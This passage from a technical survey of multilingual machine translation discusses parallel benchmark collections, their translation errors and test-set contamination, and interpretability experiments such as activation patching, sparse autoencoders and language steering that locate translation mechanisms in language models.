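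Suppose an auditor compares Portuguese sentences about football with Japanese sentences about politics. In the additive model, each vector has a meaning part $\mu$ and a language part $\lambda$. If $\bar{\mu}_A$ is the average meaning part of the sentences in language A, then, leaving the remainder aside, the mean vectors of the two languages differ by

$(\lambda_A - \lambda_B) + (\bar{\mu}_A - \bar{\mu}_B)$

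If the sentences are the same in both languages, the second bracket is zero. If one language's sentences are about football and the other's are about politics, it isn't zero, and the auditor would mistake a difference in topic for a difference between languages. Retrieval, SVCCA and CKA can't be calculated without matching sentences. Some experiments that change a model's internal state also need them. For example, *Translation Heads* replaces example translations with the same sentences in other languages, to change the language while keeping the meaning.

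Translators sometimes change the content, however. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) reports that contributors who translated test sentences into Piedmontese, a language of northern Italy, sometimes chose more general terms, shortened lists or left out details. A model would therefore be correct to give those translations slightly different vectors from the originals.

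### The main collections

| Collection | Size | Languages | Written first in | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 2,009 public sentences | more than 200 | English | News, children's books, travel guides |
| WMT24++ | 998 paragraph-sized texts | 55, plus six varieties of Romansh | English | News, literature, social media, speech |
| BOUQuET | 1,750 sentences in paragraphs | 275 | Eight other languages | Eight domains, including dialogue and fiction |
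| Gospel of John | about 880 verses | 1,561 varieties | Greek | Scripture |
| Parallel Universal Dependencies | 1,000 sentences | about 20 | Mostly English | News, Wikipedia |

FLORES+ continues FLORES-200, which Meta released with NLLB-200. The download page *FLORES-200* (2022) lists 3,001 sentences in 204 languages, taken from 842 web articles, with one of the three parts kept hidden. The Open Language Data Initiative, a community of researchers, now maintains the public parts. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) reports recent additions including Chuvash, Dargwa and two varieties of Ladin. The current rules from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, 2026) specify human translation, normally from the English original, and generally forbid contributors even to consult machine output.

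For *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025), linguists composed sentences in French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish, following a checklist of grammatical persons, genders, cases and word orders, and translated them into English themselves. Egyptian Arabic later became a source language too, and by March 2026 the collection covered 56 language families.

The last row of the table lists a set of parallel treebanks, which add a grammatical analysis to every sentence. They cover few languages, but they let a linguist count how often the object follows the verb in the test sentences instead of relying on a database entry.

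### Sentences written first in English

Translated text often keeps traces of its source, which linguists call translationese. Dale and colleagues describe a revision that changed two thirds of the Norwegian Bokmål sentences in FLORES+ to fix anglicisms, word-for-word translation and grammatical mistakes. The revised version is a harder test for English–Norwegian translation systems, which suggests that English-like Norwegian had raised their scores on the old one. The old version could also make a model's representations look better than they are, since Norwegian sentences with English idioms and word order should be easier to match with the originals.

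Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, asked native speakers to check FLORES+ in four languages. The Jinghpaw speaker pointed out that the language, spoken in northern Myanmar, has no native word for spring, because the region doesn't have four seasons, and no accepted term for a goal in football or a pit stop. The Japanese translators used the polite register throughout, although the English comes from written sources that would normally call for the neutral one. FLORES+ is therefore almost useless for studying how a model represents politeness in Japanese.

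BOUQuET reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because most of its 275 versions are still translations. Its makers found French, Indonesian, Swahili and Spanish especially useful as source languages, while agencies that worked only from English delivered poorer translations at higher cost. An auditor should note the source language of each version. The Romansh part of WMT24++, for instance, was translated from German, so it may resemble the German text more than the English for reasons unrelated to the model.

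### Errors in the translations

Taguchi and colleagues had one speaker per language judge the first 50 sentences:

| Language | Correct | Minor to major errors only | At least one critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 12 | 4 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 23 | 0 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 37 | 1 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 36 | 13 |

In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back on to the pavement because traffic is building up. In the Jinghpaw version, some people are told to move sideways and organise the houses that block the way. An encoder that gave these two sentences the same vector would be failing, but it would score as a success on translation retrieval.

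Spelling causes a different problem. It accounted for 29 of the flawed South Azerbaijani sentences, many of which lacked an invisible character that keeps a suffix from joining the preceding letter. A reader can usually work out the meaning, but the tokenizer may split the word differently, which would change the vectors. Dale and colleagues describe a revision that corrected 36% of the Tamazight sentences.

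These error rates are rough because they come from 50 sentences and a single judge per language. But they are high enough that a native speaker should read a sample of the text before an auditor blames a model for a low score in a low-resource language.

### Narrow subject matter

Taguchi and colleagues also fine-tuned the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200, the version Mathewson inspected, on Jinghpaw folktales and other narratives, dictionary examples and filtered web text. Its BLEU score for translation into English rose from 2.32 to 12.86 on held-out narratives and from 17.35 to 23.35 on dialogues, but fell from 12.77 to 6.88 on FLORES+. The fall is hard to interpret because a faithful translation of a faulty Jinghpaw sentence scores badly against the English original. But the experiment shows that FLORES+ alone can give the wrong idea of whether a model has improved.

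News and encyclopaedia text is also full of names. Taguchi and colleagues made fake translations by copying the names from each English sentence and adding filler after them, and these averaged 0.29 BLEU. If that is on the same 100-point scale as their other scores, copied names barely affect BLEU. They could affect representations much more, because a name spelled the same way in two languages enters the network as the same tokens, like "10km" in Google's stratosphere sentence. About 640 of the 997 sentences in the first part of FLORES contain names, and comparing these with the rest would show how much of the similarity depends on names.

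### Test sentences that leaked into training

*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Bloomz, a language model whose fine-tuning data included FLORES. Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU on FLORES when translating into several languages, including Tamil, but almost zero on other test sets when translating from English into Malayalam, Odia and Tamil. It had memorised the FLORES sentences in those languages and could reproduce them from many different inputs, including rather poor translations of the original.

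A model can score higher on an unseen pair because it has memorised the test sentences from other pairs. Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on FLORES sentences paired with English until it had memorised them, then tested pairs without English. BLEU rose for most of these pairs, by up to 16 points, although the model had never seen the two languages together. COMET fell for most of them, so the model had learned the target sentences rather than become better at translating.

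Researchers tested for prior exposure to FLORES by replacing names in the source sentences. When every name was replaced, Bloomz lost 10 to 20 points, but Llama, which had no known exposure to FLORES, also lost about 10. Llama's loss is unsurprising because they scored the output against the original references, which still contained the old names. Replacing the names in the references too would make the test more informative, because a model that translates rather than recalls memorized text should then lose little.

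Other collections are also at risk. Most language models have probably been trained on the Bible, and about 30% of the verses in John closely resemble verses elsewhere in the Bible. In *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter, and Vallader*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2025) chose WMT24++ partly because it was too recent for contamination to be likely. That argument weakens with each new model, because newer training data may include the benchmark.

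### What a shared English sentence loses

To test a pair such as Chinese–Japanese, researchers often treat two translations of the same English sentence as translations of each other. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, for instance, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built 960 examples from WMT24++ this way.

Pairing two translations of the same English sentence fails when the English doesn't specify details such as formality or gender. A Spanish translator might translate "Are you tired?" as "¿Está cansada?", a formal question to a woman, while a German translator writes "Bist du müde?", an informal question to a person of any gender. Both are correct, but they aren't translations of each other. A model that faithfully translates the Spanish as "Sind Sie müde?" loses points against the German reference for keeping the formality.

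The words around an English pronoun can reveal a distinction that the pronoun itself doesn't mark. *Yall should read this!* (2019) used Spanish translations to label each "you" in English parliamentary speeches as singular or plural. In a sample of 100, a human annotator agreed with about 90% of the labels and found the rest ambiguous. If a test needs English sentences that don't show the distinction, those sentences must therefore be free of such clues.

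Overall scores can't show whether a model relies on English. Vamvas and colleagues tested MADLAD-400, a dedicated translator, on Rumantsch Grischun, the standard written form of Romansh. Direct translation into German scored 58.3 on the character-based measure chrF, against 56.1 for translation through English. On another measure, xCOMET, the English route scored higher, 64.9 to 63.0. A better test uses sentences containing information that is lost in English. If the direct route keeps that information, its results must differ from those of the English route.

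### A minimal pair for Indonesian and Vietnamese

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in a single grammatical property. English "we" doesn't say whether the listener is included. Many languages have separate words for the two meanings, among them Tok Pisin, the example in *If you can distinguish, you can express* (2025). Indonesian and Vietnamese do too:

| | Listener included | Listener excluded |
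|---|---|---|
| Indonesian source | Kita akan berangkat besok. | Kami akan berangkat besok. |
| English | We will leave tomorrow. | We will leave tomorrow. |
| Vietnamese target | Chúng ta sẽ khởi hành ngày mai. | Chúng tôi sẽ khởi hành ngày mai. |

Indonesian and Tagalog would be a poor choice for testing whether a model distinguishes "we" that includes the listener from "we" that excludes the listener. Both languages use "kami" for the second meaning, so a model could translate it correctly by copying the word.

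The linguist writes perhaps a hundred such pairs and translates each sentence both directly and through English, using a model that never trained on Indonesian–Vietnamese examples. When both Indonesian sentences become the same English sentence, the second step must give the same Vietnamese for both (unless the program samples its output at random), so the English route can't get both right. If the direct route reliably gets both right, the model isn't merely translating through English.

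A model that picked a pronoun at random for each sentence would get both right in 25% of pairs, so a score above zero doesn't show that a model chooses pronouns reliably. But random picks would reverse the two pronouns just as often. The linguist should therefore take the pairs in which the two translations use different pronouns and count how many are the right way round. If 17 of 20 are, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is about 0.13%.

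Frequency can hide knowledge that the model has. In one count cited by *Who is we?* (2022), 53.4% of the uses of "we" excluded the listener and only 14.5% were inclusive. A translator may thus write "chúng tôi" every time, even if its vectors distinguish the two meanings. With access to the model's probabilities, one can check for a weaker effect. Let $p(\text{ta} \mid \text{kita})$ be the probability of the Vietnamese sentence with "chúng ta" given the Indonesian one with "kita", and so on:

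$\Delta = \log \dfrac{p(\text{ta} \mid \text{kita})}{p(\text{tôi} \mid \text{kita})} - \log \dfrac{p(\text{ta} \mid \text{kami})}{p(\text{tôi} \mid \text{kami})}$

A constant preference for "chúng tôi" lowers both terms of $\Delta$ equally, so it cancels. When both source sentences are translated through the same English sentence, $\Delta$ is exactly zero. If $\Delta$ is positive for most pairs in direct translation, the distinction reaches the decoder, though perhaps too weakly to change the output.

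Context can show in English, too, whether "we" includes the listener. "Mari kita berangkat", for example, becomes "Let's leave", which includes the listener, so the linguist has to read the English that the model actually produces and drop any pair whose two English translations differ. The test should also include a third route, through Tagalog, which marks the distinction. If the distinction survives translation through Tagalog but not through English, translating twice doesn't fully explain the loss.

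Native speakers of both languages have to judge whether each sentence sounds natural with either pronoun. In casual Indonesian, some people use "kita" even when they exclude the listener, which would make the pair an unfair test. Vietnamese speakers may prefer "chúng mình" or a kinship term, or leave the pronoun out. A second speaker should help decide whether each of these answers counts as right, wrong or undecided.

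A positive result would show that the model uses information an English version of the sentence would lack. Its vectors could still be mostly English-like, with the extra distinction added. Training through English doesn't have to erase distinctions that English lacks. *Trans-gram, Fast Cross-lingual Word-embeddings* (2016) linked French and Italian word vectors only through English, and adjectives still tended to match in gender, which English adjectives don't have. A negative result would be less informative, because the model may never have learned to use the Vietnamese pronouns correctly when translating from any language.

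### Does gender survive between Italian and French?

The closest published experiment used gender instead of "we". Cabrera and Niehues (2023), in *Gender Lost In Translation*, trained small encoder-decoders on TED talks in ten languages, with one language in every training pair, and tested the unseen pair Italian–French. In both languages, "I felt alienated" shows whether the speaker is a man or a woman. They counted how often the gender-marked words came out in the correct form, here for sentences in which speakers talk about themselves:

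| Language in every training pair | Feminine, direct | Feminine, through that language | Masculine, direct | Masculine, through that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.2% | 19.2% | 48.2% | 48.7% |
| German | 15.1% | 18.4% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Spanish | 23.8% | 29.4% | 50.6% | 45.7% |

The misses included synonyms that matched neither reference as well as words in the wrong gender. With English as the central language, direct translation kept the feminine only one point more often than translation through English. There were only 120 sentences of this kind, used in both directions, so this difference is not evidence that direct translation kept information that is lost in English. Translation through Spanish, which marks gender, kept the feminine more often than either.

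These figures come from a model with two changes that encourage language-neutral vectors. The unmodified model did worse. Across the whole test set, its direct translations matched the correct references no better than gender-reversed ones. The results are for small models from 2023, and the sentences weren't minimal pairs. Cabrera and Niehues reversed the gender in the reference translations but not in the source. Reversing it in the source too would show whether the model responds to gender or just defaults to the masculine.

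### Recent test suites

A test suite is a set of sentences chosen to examine particular features of a translation. WMT (2025) included test suites in its annual evaluation for the seventh year running. For that round, *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested the ten best English–Russian systems. The team wrote 465 items, similar to exercises for trainee translators, covering 55 lexical, grammatical and discourse phenomena. They used pass/fail rules, with human judges for unclear cases, and required translations good enough to publish because today's systems manage ordinary sentences well. The systems fell into three tiers. A suite like this can find weaknesses that an average score hides, but because its source sentences are in English, it can't test whether anything is lost when a translation passes through English.

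*Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) tests sentence vectors on 1,850 examples built from 1,212 English–Greek pairs in FLORES+. Each example has a correct Greek translation and one with a single planted error. If a model's vector for the English sentence is no closer to the correct version than to the faulty one, high similarity between translations is weak evidence that the vectors capture the detail the error changes.

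Separate reference translations for closely related Romansh varieties can reveal when a model drifts from one variety towards another. Vamvas and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large language model, to translate German into Sutsilvan, the Romansh variety with the fewest speakers. The output scored 43.7 on chrF against the Sutsilvan reference and 56.7 against the reference in Rumantsch Grischun, the standard variety. The human Sutsilvan translation scored only 48.3 against Rumantsch Grischun, so the model had evidently drifted towards the standard. A language-identification program that doesn't distinguish between Romansh varieties would have accepted the output as the right language.

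## Which internal parts produce the translation?

In the large language models researchers have tested, a small share of the attention heads strongly influences whether the model translates and into which language. Heads are the parallel units of a self-attention step, and each mixes information between tokens in its own proportions. Researchers have run far fewer such experiments on dedicated translation models, so what each of their parts does is less clear.

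### Changing a vector instead of reading it

Correlations, like probes, don't show what the model uses. Because a head's activity and the translation's quality may both depend on how easy the sentence is, a head may be more active when translations are good without helping to produce them. An intervention changes one part of the model and leaves the rest to run as usual, so any change in the translation must come from that part.

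*Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of evidence in two dedicated translation models, a small English–German model called OPUS-MT and the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200. English "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the noun it refers to, which may be in the previous sentence. The team measured how much attention each head gave to such nouns and whether this correlated with the model choosing the right pronoun. They then set a head's attention to the noun to 1% or 99%.

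Some heads attended strongly to the noun, but changing that attention made no difference. Others correlated weakly with correct answers but had a large effect. For one decoder head in OPUS-MT, forcing the attention down to 1% cut accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and raising it to 99% added more than 5. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on four language models, also found that a head's average attention does not always match its effect.

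### Activation patching on one sentence

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues used it to find the heads that matter for translating whole sentences.

Suppose a model has to translate "The octopus sleeps" into Spanish. The prompt has no instruction and doesn't name any language. It contains only five translated examples and then the sentence, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. The team compared a clean prompt with two corrupted ones, which differ like this:

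| Prompt | One of the five examples |
|---|---|
| Clean | "Good morning", "Buenos días" |
| Target language corrupted | "Good morning", "Bonjour" |
| Meaning corrupted | "Good morning", "El tren llega tarde" ("The train is late") |

In the second prompt, the five answers are correct translations into a mixture of languages. In the third, they are all in Spanish but have nothing to do with the English. Patching one head then takes four steps:

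1. Run the model on many clean prompts and average the head's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt and record the probability of the correct next token.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1. The later layers work with the changed value.
4. Compare the two probabilities:

$\Delta = \log p(\text{correct token} \mid \text{corrupted, patched}) - \log p(\text{correct token} \mid \text{corrupted})$

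If patching raises the probability of "El" from 5% to 20%, $\Delta$ is log 4, or about 1.39. The team repeated this measurement for every head. They call a head with a high $\Delta$ on the second prompt a language head, and one with a high $\Delta$ on the third a translation head.

The team also had to choose which token to test. "El" is a likely first word for many Spanish sentences, so predicting it is weak evidence that the model is preserving the meaning, and "pulpo" would be more informative. They therefore supplied the correct translation up to the point where the model's predictions for the clean and corrupted prompts differed most. When they tested the first token instead, they found mostly the same heads, though the choice mattered more in smaller models.

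### Language heads and translation heads

Lasnier and colleagues tested Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama models on 20 directions, from English into ten languages and back. Only five to ten heads, fewer than 1% of the total, stood out clearly, and they were largely the same in every direction. The top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads had a Jaccard overlap of 0.13. Two sets of 100 heads with that overlap would share 23, compared with about five if the sets were random, so the two functions are mostly but not completely separate.

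Next, the team tried to make Gemma-3-12B translate when given only the source sentence, with no instruction or examples. At each step of generation, they added the average outputs of the top 1% of language heads and the top 1% of translation heads. The model translated about as well as it did with an instruction that named both languages. Adding the outputs of only one group worked much worse.

They also did the reverse, giving the model an explicit instruction and setting the outputs of these heads to zero:

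| Heads removed | Translation from English | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Sharp collapse, with several languages mixed in a sentence | Gradual decline, output still in English |
| Translation heads | Gradual decline, with copying and poor translations | Severe loss of quality, output still in English |

Removing the same number of random heads did less damage. Producing English evidently depends little on the language heads. Similarly, dedicated translation models tend to fall back on English for unseen pairs.

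The outputs of the translation heads transferred well between translation directions. When the team combined the language heads' average outputs for English→French with the translation heads' outputs for a different direction, the model still translated into French about as well. Wolof was an exception, probably because the model handles it poorly. For most pairs of directions, the top translation head's average outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.9. Their cosine similarity with the same head's average output on ordinary web text was close to zero, so they weren't similar just because all of the head's outputs are. The top language head's outputs were similar mainly when two directions shared a target language, or for a few pairs of languages such as Spanish and Portuguese.

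Which heads seem important depends on the test. An earlier study ranked the heads of Llama-2-7B by their effect on translating single words. Lasnier and colleagues' method identified four of the top five as language heads, but the highest-ranked head had almost no effect in their test.

### Which parts carry the content of the sentence?

The averages in these experiments come from many different sentences, so they cannot contain anything specific to octopuses. The translation heads' average outputs make the model preserve the meaning of whatever sentence it receives, but that meaning has to reach the output in some other way.

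*RomanLens* (2025) illustrates a single-word test adapted from earlier work. One prompt requires translating the French word for "sun" into Hindi, and another requires translating "elephant" into a language other than Hindi. Patching a vector from the elephant prompt into early enough layers of the sun prompt makes the Hindi word for "elephant" the most probable output. This output combines the concept from the elephant prompt with the target language of the sun prompt.

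For whole sentences, Brinton and colleagues kept the correct translation fixed and swapped the source sentence for an unrelated one. They then estimated how much each head contributed to the model's preference for the translation when it had read the right source. Patching every head separately would have taken too many runs, so they used a linear approximation called attribution patching. If $z$ is a head's output with the right source, $z'$ its output with the wrong one and $M$ the preference, then

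$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_z M \cdot (z - z')$

The gradient $\nabla_z M$ measures how $M$ responds to small changes in $z$, and a single backward pass computes it for all heads.

The experiments covered all 56 directions between eight languages, 42 of them without English. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most widely shared attention heads were among the top 20 in every direction, and their effects usually had the same sign. Replacing the ten most helpful heads for a target language with their average outputs lowered BLEU about twice as much as replacing random heads in the same layers. Replacing the helpful heads also worsened the model's answers to general-knowledge questions, so these heads aren't used only for translation.

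Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated content from language by changing where the patch came from. They looked for sentences that the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. For instance, it might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri. They copied the vector at the last prompt token from the successful run into the failing run, one layer at a time. As controls, they used the vector from a different sentence and the average vector over many sentences.

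When both directions had the same target language, patching layer 17 with the matching sentence raised the chrF++ score by 1.79 points, and patching with a different sentence lowered it by 2.35. At layer 16, the choice of sentence made little difference. The result was clearer on a reading-comprehension test, where patching from a language in which the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With vectors from other questions, accuracy stayed around 26%, about chance for four options. The content therefore arrives at layer 17 in two quite different tasks.

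The target language behaved differently. When the successful run translated into English, patching at layers 15 and 16 switched the output to English, and any sentence's vector worked equally well. Most other target languages switched only at layers 22 to 24, and less reliably. At best, 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, and only 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order at different depths, though the stages were less distinct in Llama.

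Qian and Scherrer conclude that these models first default to English, then make the content available, and finally settle on the output language. Their patching result is weaker evidence for the first stage than for the second. The patched-in vectors came from prompts requesting English, so the result mainly shows how early such a request can take effect. It doesn't show that a normal translation into Swedish has an English stage, although their separate readout of the model's intermediate predictions supports the proposed order. They also patched only one token position, and the model may have computed the information elsewhere and moved it there.

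### Sparse autoencoders

A single head can contribute to several functions, so researchers also look for smaller units. One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, which Verma and colleagues also used. For a vector $h$, it first computes how active each learned feature $f$ is, then rebuilds the vector from the features:

$a(h) = \sigma(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_f a_f(h) \, d_f + c$

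The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero, $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, and $W$, $b$ and $c$ are learned. Training makes $\hat{h}$ resemble $h$ while keeping few features active. There may be 16,000 features or more, of which perhaps a hundred are active for a given token. The hope is that each feature has one function, so that changing it changes one thing. Multiplying its activation by $\alpha$ amounts to

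$h' = h + (\alpha - 1) \, a_f(h) \, d_f$

With $\alpha = 0$ the feature disappears, and with $\alpha = 2$ it doubles.

*Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) reported features in Gemma 2 that start translation, but tested them only with English prompts and English source sentences. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search in four settings: English→Chinese with an English prompt, Chinese→English with a Chinese prompt, Chinese→Japanese with an English prompt, and Chinese→Japanese with a Chinese prompt. They kept features that were strongly active in more than 60% of the examples and whose removal shifted the model's vectors in a consistent direction. In Gemma 2, this left between 42 and 83 features per setting, and 22 appeared in all four. By coincidence, Gemma 3 also had 22 features that appeared in all four settings.

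A feature that recurs across languages might look like part of a shared translation mechanism. But when the team doubled or removed each one, only one feature in Gemma 2 raised COMET in all four settings when doubled and lowered it in all four when removed. In Gemma 3, too, they singled out one feature, which had the largest effects of this kind. They then tested each model's feature in 23 combinations of source, target and prompt language:

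| | Gemma 2, layer 10 | Gemma 3, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled: significant gain in COMET | 23 of 23 settings | 19 of 23 |
| Largest gain | 7.46 points | 2.50 points |
| Removed: significant loss | 23 of 23 settings | 22 of 23 |

Five of the settings involved no English at all. They covered only Chinese and Japanese as source and target, with prompts in several languages.

In Gemma 3, the one real feature is less clearly distinct from the 21 false leads. Six of those 21 also changed the score in the expected direction in all eight tests, usually by less than a point. Removing another lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it lowered the score too, so the model evidently depends on that feature, though not as a switch for translation. Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so weaker features might matter more in combination.

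The selected feature seems to affect whether the model translates at all more than how well it translates. For English to Chinese, 35.6% of Gemma 2's unmodified outputs were not translations by the team's measure. Doubling the feature reduced this share to 21.9%, and removing the feature raised it to 52.9%. Given a news item about German strikes, the model without the feature wrote an English summary instead of translating it. Doubling the feature had little effect on summarising or on finding names, so it doesn't just improve multilingual output in general.

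### Steering the output language

Single features have been less successful at choosing a model's target language than at making it translate. Qian and Scherrer tried to switch Gemma-3-4B's output to English by removing features for the original target language and adding features for English, but at most 5% of outputs were in English. Replacing or shifting the whole vector produced English in 76% to 97% of outputs in the same kind of test. For closely related languages such as Nynorsk and Swedish, the features captured the difference between the average vectors well, but changing the features barely affected the output.

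This failure may be due to the autoencoder rather than the model, since it shows only that the tested features didn't capture the switch. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English represent other languages poorly, which makes them unreliable for steering. Nguyen and colleagues' translation feature worked across languages even though its autoencoder was trained mainly on English text. These findings may be compatible, because starting to translate is common to all target languages, unlike writing Swedish.

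A direction through the whole vector space works better. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested seven language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, Srivastav ran a principal component analysis on sentences in two languages and chose the direction $d$ that separated the languages best. Steering adds

$h' = h + \alpha \, \delta \, d$

where $\delta$ is the average distance between the languages along $d$. At $\alpha = 1$, an English vector moves about as far as the gap between English and Chinese.

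Steering from English to Chinese with $\alpha = 5$ at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B raised the share of Chinese characters from almost nothing to 99.4%. A random change of the same size gave only 2.7%, so the effect depended on the direction of the change, not just its size. Steering from Chinese to English reduced the share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random change left it at 86.6%.

The best layers differed between models and language pairs. Steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it, but there was no consistent advantage either way between Chinese and Spanish. Strong changes in late layers often made the text repetitive. A large push along this direction can change the language, but that doesn't show that the model normally selects its language this way.

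### Does grammar found in one language work in another?

Patching a whole vector replaces everything in it. Distributed alignment search is more selective, because it learns a direction that carries one property and replaces only the value along that direction. Suppose $b$ is a vector from "The man near the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and $s$ is the matching vector from "The men near the cabinet", which should continue with "are". If $a$ is a direction of length 1, the method computes

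$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a) \, a$

With $b = (3, 1)$, $s = (2, 5)$ and $a = (0, 1)$, the result is (3, 5). The first number stays the same and the second comes from the plural sentence. Training adjusts $a$ until this swap makes the model continue with "are".

An auditor can apply the direction learned from English to a pair of Italian sentences, "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" and "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola", by swapping their values along that direction. If the swap changes "è" to "sono", the English direction also controls number in Italian.

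Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, ran this test on four models and fifteen languages, though they tested no single construction in all fifteen. Besides number agreement, they studied whether a pronoun matches the gender of a name ("Mary lied because she") and whether a question word leaves a gap later in the sentence ("I know what she saw"). Directions learned in one language consistently had an effect in others.

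Changing a vector along a learned direction might disturb the model's predictions in general, so the team ran two controls. The first tested whether a direction learned for "is" and "are" could switch the model between unrelated words, such as "dog" after "man" and "run" after "men". The second applied a direction learned for one construction to a different construction. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than the effect in either control. It also persisted when the team tested number agreement and question gaps with new output words, so word-for-word correspondence is a less likely explanation.

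Transfer was stronger between typologically similar languages, with similarity measured by lang2vec's syntax vectors. This held for all three constructions at all nine sentence positions tested. Language family alone predicted transfer poorly, as languages from the same family often didn't group together by how well their directions transferred. But the more similar languages also tended to share more tokens, related words and Grambank features, and the study had too few languages to separate these influences. Shared tokens can't explain all of the transfer, because it exceeded the controls even between languages with different scripts.

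In mGPT, the only model here with open training data, languages similar to many others both gave and received more transfer. The amount of training text mattered less, except for gender agreement, where it was strongly correlated with transfer. These correlations are tentative because they cover only 7 to 13 languages.

The learned directions cover only part of how a model handles grammar. An English direction for singular and plural doesn't show how the model handles the Arabic dual, a separate form for two things. Boguraev and colleagues also used template sentences within a single language, so they did not test whether these directions carry grammatical number from a source sentence into its translation.

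### Interventions on dedicated translators

Published interventions on encoder-decoders are few and mostly older. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian translator, which lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) describes how Bau and colleagues changed individual neurons associated with grammar. They could change the tense of a translation fairly well, but had less success with gender and number.

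Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) address the question of shared parts more directly in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* Their model translated French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. They repeatedly removed the head whose removal lowered BLEU the least, and found that about 30% of the heads were expendable. The most important heads were largely the same for all five languages, with a few exceptions, including a cross-attention head that was useful for the four European languages but not for Korean. Since the model translated only into English, the experiment could not reveal heads that select a target language.

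The language tag itself is easier to test. Qu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which removing the tag at inference made a model translate any source sentence into English. Mathewson suggests a follow-up study of NLLB-200 that would also look for the parts that add and remove language identity.

### Could these parts handle an unseen pair?

A model doesn't need a separate mechanism for every language pair if one set of heads carries the target language and another makes the model preserve meaning. It could combine what it learned about writing Spanish with what it learned about translating from Portuguese. The transfer of translation-head outputs between translation directions supports this, as do the heads that Brinton and colleagues found in all 56 directions. Shared grammatical directions would help too, though the typological pattern suggests they would help less for distant languages.

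None of these language-model experiments establishes that the pairs were unseen. The training data of most such models are largely unknown and may include, for example, translations between Chinese and Japanese. All 20 directions that Lasnier and colleagues tested were also to or from English.

A dedicated translation model with known training data would allow a proper test. One candidate is an English-centred model that gives the target tag only to the decoder and often writes English when asked to translate Portuguese into Spanish. For each decoder head, the test would average the head's output over English→Spanish translations, which the model was trained on, and patch that average into the Portuguese→Spanish run. If the output changes from English to good Spanish, the model was failing on the unseen pair mainly because it selected the wrong language. If the output is Spanish with the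 wrong meaning, the next step is to patch in vectors from the English version of the same sentence and compare the result with that of patching in vectors from an unrelated one. If only the matching sentence improves the translation, that would show that content was missing or unusable on the unseen pair.

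## Can a representation with no readable structure be put into words?

A representation with no readable structure can be partly put into words. Several methods turn a model's vectors into words, but each relies on a separate tool to produce them, and the tool adds content that was not in the vectors. To tell which content came from the vectors, an auditor can run the tool on noise or on the vectors of a different sentence and compare the outputs.

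### Why a single coordinate need not mean anything

The obvious approach is to take a vector of 1,024 numbers and work out what each number stands for. There may be no answer. Suppose a layer represents verbs with two numbers, the first for plural (1) or singular (−1) and the second for past (1) or present (−1). Now rotate all the vectors by 45 degrees:

| Verb form | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
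| Plural, past | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Plural, present | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Singular, past | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Singular, present | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

The first rotated coordinate is positive for plural present, negative for singular past and zero for the rest, which matches no category in grammar. But the next layer loses nothing. If it used the weights (1, 0) to detect plurals before, it can now use (0.71, 0.71) and get the same answers. In general, for a vector $h$, a rotation $R$ and the next layer's weights $W$,

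$(W R^\top)(R h) = W h$

In a real translator, each layer adds to a running vector, called the residual stream, that later layers read. One could rotate this stream by rotating everything that writes to it or reads from it, and the translations would stay the same apart from rounding. So the readable version scores no better on the training objective than any of its rotations.

Applying the same rotation to every language's vectors leaves most of an audit's measurements unchanged, including cosines, retrieval accuracy and CKA. A linear probe retrained on the rotated vectors can do just as well. Del and Fishel's neuron-wise correlation is an exception because it compares the vectors coordinate by coordinate.

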